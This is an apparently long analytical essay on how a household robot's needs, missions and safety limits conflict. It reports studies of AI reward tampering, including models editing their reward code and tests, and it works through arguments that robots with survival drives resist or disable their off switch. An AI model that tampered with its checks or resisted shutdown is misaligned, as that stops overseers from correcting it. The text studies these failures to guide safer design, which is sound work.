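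The robot acted on its best option only if that option scored at least 0.2 higher than the next, which stops small scoring errors from making the robot switch needlessly. The rule could fail when two people are in equal danger. Neither rescue would lead by 0.2, so, on a strict reading, the robot would carry on with whatever it was doing. A better rule would compare new options with the current rescue, and choose between equal rescues at random if none had begun.

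### Loops and paralysis

In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) lists 14 ways a robot can get stuck even though each of its decisions makes sense by its own rules. His simulated robot searches a grid for food. He uses the order of Asimov's laws as shorthand for three measures: how quickly the robot helps someone, how quickly it obeys a command to proceed, and how little energy it uses.

Some of these failures can happen when a robot has just two nearly equal routes. If it replans at every step, tiny changes in its estimates can send it right, then up, then right again. In another case, which Howard calls paralysis, starting to move carries a small extra penalty. Waiting one more moment then always looks slightly better than committing to either route, so the robot never sets off.

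A robot can also get stuck in a loop when its estimates don't change. In Howard's example, the robot always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest "fear" value. Square A has a value of 0.1, and its neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the robot moves from A to the 0.3 square, B. From B it can move to squares with a value of 0.4 or back to A, so it returns to A and repeats the two moves forever. Howard suggests a small penalty for undoing the last move. To make the robot choose a 0.4 square over A, the penalty has to exceed 0.3, which is as large as B's value, so designers can't assume that a very small penalty will be enough.

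Changing priorities can cause the same trouble. Howard describes a robot whose aversion to risk jumps after a scare and then fades, so it switches between a short, risky route and a long, safe one even though the map hasn't changed. In the kitchen, the robot might take the long way round the table when it hears a child's voice from the hall, turn back when the voice stops, and reverse again when the child next speaks.

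Howard's remedies resemble the two thresholds that keep a robot on its charger. The robot commits to a plan for a few steps, switches only for a clear improvement, and averages its estimates over time. Sticking to a plan could be dangerous if someone stepped into the robot's way, so the robot cancels the plan at once if it predicts a breach of the safety margin. In other cases, the delay in switching does little harm.

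Howard argues that such fixes aren't enough. A robot that has learned to fear a place may take long detours even when it can see the whole map and there is a short, safe route. Commitment would only make it follow the detour more steadily. He therefore proposes a program that evolves new worlds to provoke the worst failures, so designers can find out when they need to change the robot's architecture. The catalogue relies on constructed examples in a simple grid, so it is more useful as a list of things to test than as evidence of how often real robots get stuck.

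### Weights the robot adjusts itself

Designers often can't tell in advance which weights will work best, so in 2021 Romero and colleagues let their Baxter robot adjust its own. Its drives for parts, approval and light all started with a weight of 0.5. Every 500 time steps, the robot either kept its current weights or tried new ones, and it was supposed to keep whichever set left its drives better satisfied overall. The experiment lasted 20,000 steps, or 40 trials. Halfway through, the task changed so that the robot also had to show the assembled parts to the supervisor.

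The researchers report that the robot adapted its weights to the new task. They also concluded that only the order of the weights mattered, not their size. That may be because each drive in the experiment was either satisfied or unsatisfied. If every unsatisfied drive counts as 1, the one with the largest weight always takes priority, so the weighted sum works like a hierarchy. With graded drives, the size of the weights also matters. For a battery shortfall of 0.1 to take priority over an untidiness of 0.7, the battery's weight has to be more than seven times the weight for tidiness.

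The method works for outcomes that show up in every trial, such as the number of finished parts, but not for rare accidents. Suppose the household robot tries setting the weight on people's safety to zero, and this gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance of hurting someone at each step. A trial of 500 steps would pass without an injury 99.5% of the time. The robot would probably also get more dishes done, so it would keep the new weight. Over 20,000 steps, it would have about an 18% chance of hurting someone.

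Mistakes in the adjustment rule are another danger. The pseudocode from Romero and colleagues keeps a new set of weights when its "global drive value" is higher, although they write that the robot should minimise this value. This is probably a notation error, and it would do little harm on an assembly table. But a robot that used such a rule to adjust its safety weight could learn to neglect people.

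The designer should fix the weight on harm to people, its place at the top of the ranking and the tolerated level of risk, so that neither the user nor the robot can change them. If the robot uses a weighted sum near people, the designer also has to cap the value of a mission, because raising a mission from 1 point to 5 loosens the safety limit as much as cutting the penalty for harm to a fifth. The charging rules need less protection. The battery's emergency reserve should stay fixed, but above that the robot can learn whether the household prefers it to charge before or after dinner.

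## When a learned mission works against a fixed need

A user can undermine one of a robot's needs without noticing. Baldassarre and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a robot to visit people during the day with a full battery, and so rewards it for charging at night. They suggest that if this reward is too weak, the user could also give the robot the purpose "Do not recharge during day time".

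They don't work out what follows from this. Suppose it is eleven in the morning and the robot's charge is down to 0.1. Reaching a charger is worth 0.9 to the robot, the share of charge that is missing. The ban on daytime charging has no stated penalty, but the same user sets a penalty of 10 for visiting someone at night. If daytime charging carries the same penalty, its total value is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. Staying away from the charger has a value of zero, because nothing in the scenario penalises a flat battery, so the robot stays away. The household robot, which draws 40 W from a 100 Wh battery, would stop about 15 minutes later.

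A much smaller penalty would also have ruled out daytime charging at every battery level, because the energy utility never exceeds 1 and any penalty above 1 outweighs it. A penalty of 0.7 would have been sensible, since the robot would then charge by day only when its battery was below 0.3. But a user who picks a number to express annoyance has no reason to know that the robot weighs it against a utility whose scale the designer chose.

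The ban also works against the user's aim, because it limits the household robot to one battery's worth of work, at most two and a half hours. Without the ban, the robot can stop to recharge and work for about eight hours of a twelve-hour day.

A robot that looks far enough ahead might break the ban by itself. Each daytime visit in the scenario earns 2 points, one for the mission and one for the person's smile, so five more visits would outweigh the 9.1 points the robot loses by charging. But its survival would then depend on how many visits it expects and how heavily it discounts them.

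If the designer ranks charging first in a hard hierarchy, the robot drives to the charger at eleven despite the user's ban. In most homes that is a better mistake than running out of power, because a charging robot can soon go back to work, whereas someone has to push a dead 60 kg robot across the house. But the user may have had a good reason for the ban. If the afternoon sun overheats the charger, the ban is a precaution against fire, and a robot that puts its battery first overrides it. The designer can safely let users make the need to avoid harm stricter, as long as they can't loosen it.

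The robot can sometimes obey the user without running out of power. It could park beside the charger and sleep until dark. If it draws 1 W while asleep, its last 10 Wh will last until nine in the evening. Better still, when the user first states the ban, the robot could explain that it would manage only two and a half hours of work a day and ask what the ban is for.

### Outweighing a need or putting it out of reach

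The ban overrides the battery need by outweighing it, as the bonus for tasty food did in Keramati and Gutkin's simulation of overeating. The designer can give the need more weight. Baldassarre and colleagues multiply each utility by a priority. With a priority of 12, the energy need would outweigh a penalty of 10 whenever the charge was below about 17%, so the robot would obey the ban for most of the day and break it only when its battery was low. But if the user later raised the penalty to 12, the robot would never charge by day, so penalties need a cap, just as the value of a mission does.

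Giving a need more weight doesn't help when a mission cuts the robot off from what it needs. Suppose the user asks a robot in the kitchen to shut the door to keep the cat out. The robot can push the door shut but can't turn the knob to open it again, and its charger is in the hall. Its battery is at 0.8, so its battery drive is zero, and even under a hard hierarchy it carries out the mission. Charging ranks first once the level falls below 0.3, but by then the robot can't get to the charger, and two hours after it shut the door its battery is empty.

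The energy barrier described earlier has the same weakness if the robot calculates the energy it needs to get home only from its present surroundings. Before it shuts the door, it has to work out how much energy the trip would take with the door shut. It needs this check only for actions it can't undo, such as shutting that door or dropping its charging cable behind a cupboard, but it has to recognise those actions first.

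Learning agents readily take irreversible steps if nothing in their reward counts against them. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds for testing such agents. In one, a box stands in the agent's way. The shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, while a slightly longer route keeps it movable. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal quickly, and both learning algorithms the researchers tried took the short route. Nothing in that world depended on the box, so the test shows only that agents ignore what their reward leaves out. A battery drive that reads zero likewise doesn't account for the locked door.

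### Changing the reading instead of the world

A robot acts on readings of its needs, so it can make a need appear satisfied by changing the reading. Researchers call this *reward tampering* when the altered reading or calculation produces the robot's reward.

Another of the DeepMind worlds rewarded an agent for every tomato plant that it saw as watered. On one square, the agent put a bucket over its head and then saw every plant as watered, even the dry ones. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket because it earned more reward than watering.

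A household robot could find a similar shortcut. Suppose its software resets the charge estimate to 100% whenever the charger signals a full battery, and one worn contact sends that signal by mistake. A robot rewarded for reducing its battery drive would get the full reward within a second of touching that contact, whereas real charging would take many minutes. If it learns by trial and error, it will probably come to prefer the worn contact.

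A mission can create a reason to tamper even when the need carries no reward. Suppose the robot earns a point for each dish it puts away, and a safety filter slows its arm whenever the camera detects a person nearby. If the policy also controls where the camera points, it may learn to keep the camera on the worktop because the robot then puts away more dishes. The filter still works, but it no longer receives pictures of the person. The designer can give the filter its own fixed camera, or have the robot treat every area it can't see as occupied, so that looking away slows the arm.

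Language models have tampered with their own reward in a test built to allow it. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating, beginning with flattery. In a final task outside the training, a model could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 trials. Although the rate was low and the models had been rewarded for cheating, the experiment is a good reason to store a robot's need functions where the planning model can't write to them.

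Tom Everitt, who has studied the problem at DeepMind, and his colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. They propose that an agent should judge future situations by its current reward function. A robot that plans this way gains nothing by rewriting its battery drive, because a flat battery is still bad according to its current drive. This doesn't solve the bucket problem, where the reward function stays the same but the sensor gives it false information. For the battery, a second measurement such as voltage would catch many false readings, as long as the robot can't reset both at once.

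### Pressure from an unmet need

An unmet need can also give the robot a reason to break a rule. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tested this in Butter-Bench (2025), a benchmark in which language models control a robot vacuum cleaner doing errands in an office. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%.

In a separate test of restraint, the robot's battery was low, its charger didn't work, and someone offered it a charger in return for a picture of an open laptop's screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a blurred picture, and the researchers think it didn't recognise that the contents were confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed the laptop's location.

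It is hard to tell from this whether the low battery made a difference. Both models might have done the same with a full battery, and the blurred picture may be due to poor vision more than to the low battery. A better test would be to make the same request many times at different charge levels. If the models complied more often as the battery ran down, a designer would have reason to keep the charge level out of the planning model's prompt and let ordinary code send the robot to charge.

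### Places the designer never considered

A mission can also take the robot somewhere its need functions no longer represent its needs as the designer intended. In January, the user sends the kitchen robot to the shed for firewood. Cold lithium batteries deliver less energy than warm ones, so a reserve that was ample in the kitchen may not get the robot back. Moving the charger to the shed may not help, because charging most lithium batteries below freezing damages them and many chargers prevent it. The robot may be stranded even though it has followed its departure rule correctly and no mission has outweighed its needs.

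A policy can also learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the need during training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent in a video game to fetch a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent could still jump over obstacles well, but it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

The household robot might have practised only in homes where the charger stood beside the front door. When the family takes it to a holiday flat where the charger is somewhere else, it may drive to the front door without difficulty and wait there until its battery dies. If the robot checked whether current was flowing, it could detect the mistake and ask for help. Varying the charger's position during training would make the mistake less likely.

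### From a spoken request to a weight

Users will mostly state missions in ordinary speech, and translating their words for the robot can introduce conflicts that nobody intended. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested their chain of language models on three jobs: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets and stacking cylinders by size. For each job they wrote 15 vague requests of the kind a non-expert might make, such as placing the apples "where they belong".

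They first measured how close each request came to a full description they had written by hand. A program turned both texts into lists of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Pictures of the intended result raised the scores, but conversation with the user raised them further and made them much more consistent. The model and the user needed an average of 3 rounds of conversation with a picture and 4.5 without one, sometimes as many as 11.

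This similarity measure is poor at detecting when a mission conflicts with a need. Programs of this kind often give high scores to two sentences that differ only by the word "not", because nearly all their words match. "Recharge during the day" and "do not recharge during the day" could therefore score as almost identical, although following the second can drain the robot's battery.

Ambiguity, the likely cause of the 6 failures in stacking, may be easier to detect. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that a clear purpose gave essentially the same drives every time they ran the system, while an ambiguous one often gave different drives. They suggest going back to the user when the drives differ. This check would take little effort and probably be useful, but it wouldn't detect the problem with the daytime ban. The ban is clear, so the system could produce the same drive five times in a row,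 and that drive could still drain the battery.

The weights are harder to defend. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues define a mission's weight as its importance to the user's purpose, yet in their example with apples the weights simply rise with the order of the steps:

| Step | Weight |
|---|---|
| Red apple in the hand | 0.2 |
| Red apple on the right | 0.4 |
| Green apple in the hand | 0.6 |
| Green apple on the left | 0.8 |

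The green apple is no more important than the red one, but it has a higher weight because it comes second. The model is instructed to give later steps higher weights so that the robot works through them in the intended order.

Weighting a step by its position in a mission does little harm while missions compete only with one another, but it matters once the robot compares them with a need on the same scale. Suppose the battery has a weight of 0.5 and is at 0.1, which is 0.2 below its set point, so charging scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Putting away a sponge has a drive of 0.4. If it is the first of four steps, it scores 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the robot charges. If the user moves it to the last step, its score rises to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the robot carries on cleaning. By reordering the chores, the user has unknowingly lowered the priority of charging.

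The size of the drives can matter even more than the weights. The drive for having the red apple in the hand is the distance between hand and apple plus a term that is 1 whenever the gripper is empty. It is therefore at least 1 until the robot grasps something, and scores at least 0.2 even with the lowest weight. A flat battery has a shortfall of 0.3 and scores only 0.15, so even the least important step in the list would outrank charging at every battery level.

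A designer could fix this by scaling every mission's drive to between 0 and 1 and capping its weight at 0.8, so that no single mission could score more than 0.8. With a weight of 3.4, the battery would score 0.82 at 6% charge, which is enough to send the robot home from the kitchen before it starts using its reserve. The designer could instead rank the battery's emergency level above all missions, which would achieve the same result without this arithmetic.

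Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues report no test, even on the real robot, in which a mission conflicts with the need to stay charged or to keep people safe. The model that writes the missions receives a list of the robot's needs, so it may avoid some conflicts. Researchers could test this by writing another 45 requests, each of which would violate a need if the robot carried it out, and counting how many the system questions. The system can already reply that a purpose is impossible for the robot, and it could be extended to reply that a purpose is possible but would drain the battery.

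### When a mission matches a purpose

Even a well-translated mission may only partly match the user's purpose. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap between the states of the world that each specifies, possibly weighting it by utility.

The weighting makes a large difference. Suppose the user would be happy with any of ten arrangements of the kitchen cupboards. The robot's mission covers eight of them, plus one the user doesn't care about and one that puts the bleach next to the soft drinks. If each good arrangement is worth 1 to the user, the neutral one 0 and the one with the bleach −10, the robot's ten arrangements add up to −2. A robot that chose among them at random would pick a good one 80% of the time, but would still do worse on average than one that left the cupboards alone.

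Baldassarre and colleagues then separate two kinds of user. One is content if the robot can reliably reach at least one state that fulfils the purpose. For this user, the robot should aim for the state it is best at producing. The other wants the robot to be able to reach every such state, because the choice between them will come later. The robot's score for this user is its average competence,

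$$\frac{\int_G R(o)\,do}{\int_G do}$$

where $G$ is the set of observations that count as success and $R(o)$ is, for instance, the robot's chance of producing observation $o$ within a fixed time.

Suppose the dishes can go in four places, and the robot succeeds with probability 0.95, 0.9, 0.15 and 0. A user who only wants the worktop clear should be satisfied, since the robot can use the first place and will nearly always succeed. But if the user wants to choose the place each evening, the robot's average success rate across the four places is only 0.5, and it can't reach one of them. It would be useful for the robot to find out which kind of user it has before it accepts a mission.

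Both conditions concern only the result. A robot that puts every plate in the right cupboard meets them even if it then runs out of charge in the middle of the floor or bruises someone on the way. The framework deals with needs separately, through priorities. A further condition could cover these cases by having the robot accept a mission only if it can keep every need satisfied throughout and still be able to satisfy them afterwards. The mission in the locked kitchen door example would fail this test even if the robot were fully charged. The robot would have to plan ahead to apply the test, and its plans would sometimes be wrong, but it would catch the more obvious conflicts before work began.

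The way a robot acquires a mission affects which errors are likely. Baldassarre and colleagues mention three ways to match the mission to the user's purpose: the designer can build the purpose in, the robot can infer it from examples of what the user wants, or the robot and user can share a representation such as language. Examples can mislead the robot about its own needs. If the user shows it a tidy kitchen twice, and both times the charger happened to be unplugged to make room for the kettle, the robot may conclude that a tidy kitchen has an unplugged charger. With language, the user and the robot can agree on a sentence but disagree about what it refers to. For example, they may disagree about whether "during day time" includes half past four on a December afternoon, when it is already dark.

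### How much misalignment to accept

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that errors like these will never disappear altogether. They ask how people can responsibly develop robots that keep learning in places their designers have never seen. Two of the researchers, Richard Duro and Vieri Giuliano Santucci, also helped devise the purpose framework.

They reject building robots that are moral agents in their own right, because nobody knows how to do it, it might require something like consciousness, and such an agent might hold different values from ours anyway. The alternative is to give the robot a set of human values. They see four difficulties with this, which the daytime ban can illustrate. First, someone must have the authority to choose the values, but the parent who wants the charger off by day may disagree with the grandmother who relies on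 the robot every afternoon. Second, a short list of values leaves much open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts, such as between keeping the house quiet and helping the grandmother. Third, values change, so the ban may still be in place after the baby no longer naps. Fourth, the robot may not capture everything the family meant by the ban.

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice. The four difficulties don't quite prove this, because each shows that something might go wrong, which doesn't mean that something must go wrong with every robot. For a large fleet, though, the weaker claim matters nearly as much, because even very rare mistakes add up.

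The difficulties also don't apply equally to everything a robot should do. People disagree about noise, privacy and how to load a dishwasher, but almost everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't break a person's fingers. The need to avoid such injuries is difficult to meet mostly because of sensing and control, though people may still disagree about values when the designer has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

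Van Lier and colleagues want designers to ask when the remaining misalignment is acceptable instead of aiming for the greatest possible alignment. They compare a robot to a playground, where children will fall, so the builder makes sure they can't fall far or onto anything hard. They define misalignment as acceptable when the risk of harm that remains after all precautions is limited and justified, and people can still revise their assessment of it.

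Van Lier and colleagues have a good reason for the change. A robot can be closely aligned by most measures and still do something intolerable. One robot might put one plate in twenty in the wrong cupboard, while another makes a single mistake in 10,000 actions, which is to pour boiling water on someone. The second makes far fewer mistakes, but no family would choose it. A better measure of alignment would count the scald for more, but the designer would then have to decide how bad a scald is and how rare it must be, which is the question the researchers want designers to ask.

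Designers should keep trying to reduce a robot's risk after it falls below the acceptable limit, because otherwise they may leave in a fault that a cheap software change would remove. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A robot maker could likewise sell a robot only if its risk is acceptable, and still reduce that risk further where the cost is modest.

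The three tests give sensible answers in the easier cases. If the daytime ban leaves a kitchen robot with a flat battery, the harm is small, and the user chose the ban and can lift it. The same flat battery is much less acceptable if the robot also reminds someone to take heart medicine. If a shove could cause a serious fall, a robot that shoves people aside to reach its charger fails the first test, even if it does so rarely.

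"Justified" is harder to apply because the person who benefits may not be the one at risk. A robot that tidies its owner's kitchen may have a small chance of burning a visiting toddler, who never agreed to that risk. On a playground, the children who might fall are also the ones having fun, and their parents can see the climbing frame. A robot that learns may also behave differently a month after it is inspected, while a climbing frame stays the same height.

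That is why the third test matters so much for these robots, but hardwired needs make it hard to meet. If nobody can change a need, a force limit that turns out to be too high for frail people will stay in place. If the user can change it, the user's next mission may loosen it. The maker could keep the power to revise the limit, record near misses across many homes and tighten the limit when the evidence supports doing so. Loosening it should require a further check, such as approval from an independent body, because the maker gains from faster robots while the people around them bear the risk.

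## Self-preservation, people's safety and the off switch

The household robot already protects itself by leaving for the charger in time, resting a hot motor and avoiding collisions that would bend its gripper. Its designer could go further and give it a general need to keep running. The robot would then have a reason to resist being switched off. Guarding against damage gives it no such reason, because switching it off doesn't damage it. Asimov's third law avoids this conflict by ranking self-protection below obedience, but some researchers think self-preservation should play a much larger part.

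### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. In animals with minds, feelings reflect the state of the body and help regulate behaviour. A machine that had to keep its own body within workable limits might, under certain conditions, acquire something equivalent to feelings, which would give it motivation and a new way to evaluate its actions. Man and Damasio suggest drawing on soft robotics, and cite work on electronic skin that can locate damage.

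They also expect such machines to work better across a range of environments. This is plausible for some tasks. A robot whose fingertips detected the first signs of damage could put down a hot baking tray without a rule about trays. It wouldn't need to feel anything, since a reward for reducing a drive can be enough to guide behaviour.

Damasio compares AI with human sociopaths, who can work out what other people feel without caring about it. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable reports Damasio's view that an empathic AI has to behave as if harm to others were harm to itself. A designer would give the machine internal variables that represent its "integrity" or "health", which bad actions would disturb and good actions would stabilize. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) go further and call artificial vulnerability necessary to prevent sociopathic robots.

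The designer still has to decide which actions disturb the robot's internal variables. If pressing too hard on a hand lowers the robot's "health" by 0.2, that is the same as an ordinary penalty of 0.2, and a valuable enough mission can outweigh it. Making a robot vulnerable doesn't by itself protect people either, because the robot could guard its gripper carefully and still ignore a person's foot underneath it.

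### Coupling one drive to another

Man and Naoto Yoshida tested a way to connect the two in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the study in which agents helped a partner only when the partner's condition affected their own drive. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Only one of the two agents, the "possessor", can reach the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner.

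Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of falling to low at each step unless the agent gets food, and low energy stays low until it does. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In the coupled version, the possessor's total drive is

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

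Suppose the possessor is high and its partner is low. If the possessor passes the food, it takes a 10% risk of becoming low itself, which adds 0.29 to its expected drive. Its partner's drive falls by 2.94, and half of that counts toward the possessor's total, lowering it by 1.47. Passing is therefore better than eating by about 1.18. Without the coupling, passing would only raise the possessor's expected drive by 0.29.

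For this single step, any weight above 0.1 would make the possessor share. But when both agents are low, eating reduces the total by 2.94 and passing reduces it by only 1.47, so the possessor feeds itself first.

A harder version had a row of five positions, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other. The possessor couldn't read its partner's energy level directly. It saw only an expression, five numbers that a fixed function calculated from that level. Both agents had the same function, so the possessor could learn to interpret expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own energy level.

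| What the possessor had | Average steps before either agent failed |
|---|---|
| Sight of its partner's expression, no coupling | 342–356 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 |
| Coupling and sight of its partner's expression | 2,625–2,812 |

An agent that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps in this world, so possessors without the coupling seem to have given almost no help. In a third world, both agents could move, but an accident occasionally left one unable to move. Coupled agents learned to carry food to a stranded partner.

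The results are good evidence that an agent will help another when its objective includes the other's needs. They are weaker evidence that the helper must be vulnerable itself, because the researchers didn't test an agent that cared only about its partner. Such an agent might starve because it would have no direct reason to eat, but that would only show that a helper has to keep itself running.

The method would also be harder to use with people. A robot doesn't wince when its battery is low, so it can't learn to read a person's face from its own expressions. It would have to learn from examples of people, and might conclude that someone is comfortable when she isn't, because a stroke has affected her face.

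Because coupling uses a weighted sum, it can also put the robot's safety ahead of a person's. With a weight of 0.5, the household robot would protect its gripper before preventing an equally bad injury to the person making tea. A weight above 1 would reverse this, but enough danger to the robot could still outweigh her injury. Coupling could sensibly be used to make a robot more helpful, for example by getting it to fetch a chair for someone who looks tired, while a separate limit prevents it from hurting people.

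### Care from mortality

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, suggest that care could also emerge without a designer connecting the drives. They describe a mortal agent, whose sensors, motors and policy can be damaged. Unless it acts, it drifts towards a state it can't recover from. To survive for long, it should seek *empowerment*, the ability to influence a variety of future states.

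In a simple world where every action has a certain result, empowerment is

$$E = \log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about within a given time. A robot that can bring about eight has an empowerment of 3 bits. A dead robot has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is zero.

Other agents affect what the robot can do. A person who opens doors, for example, lets it reach more rooms, so it has a reason to look after her. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that because an agent can predict and coordinate with reliable partners, it may come to treat them as part of itself, and so protect them as part of protecting itself.

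The idea could help robots avoid irreversible actions. A robot that valued its future options would have been less likely to shut itself in the kitchen, away from its charger.

The robot's interest in keeping its options open is a less reliable basis for protecting people. A visiting toddler gives the robot no new options, and a grandmother who keeps unplugging the charger reduces the ones it has. Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that restricting others is often a poor long-term strategy. That may be true, but a person's safety shouldn't depend on how useful she is to the robot.

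They report no experiments of their own. They cite Yoshida and Man's results as support, but those results also count against the idea that care emerges by itself, because uncoupled agents didn't learn to help even though the run ended for both when the partner starved. However, the simulation then restarted, and the agents received no extra penalty for its ending, so they weren't fully mortal. A better test would make the loss permanent and vary how useful the partner is.

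Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown. They think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, but offer no evidence for this. Their definition of death makes the problem worse, because it covers any state the agent can't leave by its own actions, even if someone else could restore it. A robot that its owner switches off every night would therefore die every night. A designer who used this approach should at least make the robot expect to be switched on again in the morning.

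### Staying on to finish the job

A robot may have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gives it a need to survive. Omohundro (2008) made this argument with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so staying on serves its goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot expects someone to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill that person, because a goal that concerns only chess gives murder no negative weight.

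Omohundro wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic behind these drives, but that many clever people still rejected it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program searches only through chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside that search, so more computing power wouldn't make the program try to stop people from unplugging it.

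This is a good objection to the claim about ordinary chess programs. It works less well for a household robot, which has to plan with physical objects. A plug is another object the robot can move, and the robot may be able to predict what happens when someone pulls the plug out.

Omohundro's argument shows that such a robot has a reason to resist being switched off, but the robot will act on it only if it can predict what the switch does, can prevent it and has no stronger reason not to. The strength of that reason also depends on the mission. A robot that earns a point for every dish it puts away, without limit, always loses future points when it is switched off. A robot rewarded for reducing the share of dishes out of place loses nothing once they are all put away.

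### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch. In their model, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without letting her intervene, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

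Suppose the household robot finds a pile of papers on the worktop. It estimates a 70% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth 1 point to the person. Otherwise they are her tax records, and throwing them away is worth −2 points.

| Robot's choice | Rubbish (70%) | Tax records (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and throw them away | 1 | −2 | 0.1 |
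| Propose it and wait | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best because the person knows whether the papers are rubbish. She lets the robot continue if they are and switches it off if they aren't. The robot therefore gains 0.6 points on average by leaving the switch alone, even though it expects a slight benefit from throwing the papers away.

This works only if her decision reflects what she wants. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth 0.05, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. But if she makes the wrong choice only one time in ten, waiting is still worth 0.57.

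The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish, acting at once is worth 0.97, while waiting for the same person's decision, with her error rate unchanged, is worth about 0.89, so the robot would override her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is right not to give the toddler an off switch, but a robot that is wrongly confident will also deny one to an adult.

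This is a particular problem for a robot that learns. After a year in the same kitchen, it will be more certain about what the family wants and so will have less reason to defer to them. The designer could keep it artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Their model also covers only one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could also learn from the papers, it might disable the switch, read them and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the model's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes as typically unrealistic. It extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

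### Adding a need to survive

In this game, being off is worth zero. A fixed survival need adds a penalty $S$ whenever someone switches the robot off. If $S$ is 0.5, waiting in the example with the papers is worth $0.7 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.55$, so the robot still waits. If $S$ is 3, waiting is worth −0.2, and the robot disables the switch and throws the papers away.

More generally, suppose an action has a probability $p$ of being a mistake that costs the person $L$, and she switches the robot off only when it is a mistake. The advantage of waiting over acting is then

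$$p\,(L - S)$$

The robot waits only if her loss from the mistake, $L$, would be larger than the robot's loss from being off, $S$. Uncertainty therefore no longer solves the problem. When $S$ is larger than $L$, a higher chance of a mistake gives the robot a stronger reason to disable the switch, because it expects that she is more likely to use it.

Any survival need of this kind therefore leaves some mistakes that the robot won't let people correct. If $S$ is 0.5, she can stop it from throwing away her tax records, but not from putting a plate in the wrong cupboard, a loss to her of 0.1. Human error lowers the limit on $S$ further. If the robot is 99% sure it should throw the papers away and she makes the wrong choice one time in a hundred, $S$ has to be below 0.5 for the robot to wait, even though losing the records would be a loss to her of 2.

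A designer could reasonably conclude that the robot should have no general need to survive. It can still have needs to avoid overheating or breaking its gripper, as long as being switched off doesn't count as damage.

### Survival in simulated agents

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) used a text adventure to study whether a survival drive would make agents behave worse towards others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote dangerous situations with four choices each. A separate instance of GPT-4o decided which choices the player would survive and scored how ethical each choice was, from 0 for cruelty to 100 for love.

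Three agents played to survive. Two were small neural networks that estimated the chance of surviving each choice, one trained by simulated evolution and the other by statistical updating. The third was GPT-4o. Each played 500 easy, 500 medium and 500 hard situations, with training after each set, and then 300 test situations of mixed difficulty. Their ethical scores didn't count as a reward.

None of the agents became measurably less ethical as danger increased. For the two networks, the correlations between danger and ethics were 0.07 and 0.03, neither of them statistically significant. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.12, so it chose slightly more ethical options when danger was high, but danger accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Waldner and Miikkulainen's correlations don't support the claim in their introduction that the statistically trained agent resorted to unethical behaviour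 as danger rose.

The experiment was a weak test of conflicts between survival and ethics because the two rarely conflicted in the game. In the medium situations, choices that led to survival were more ethical on average (scoring 51.5) than deadly ones (41.7). In the hard situations, the scores were almost equal. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote and judged the game. A better test would include many situations in which the player can survive only by hurting someone.

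In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) set up a conflict between staying alive and not harming others. They put language models in a simulated world where moving used 2 units of energy, standing still used 1, and an agent died at zero. They described the world and the possible actions to the models but didn't tell them to survive. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Each could share energy with the other, or kill the other and take its energy.

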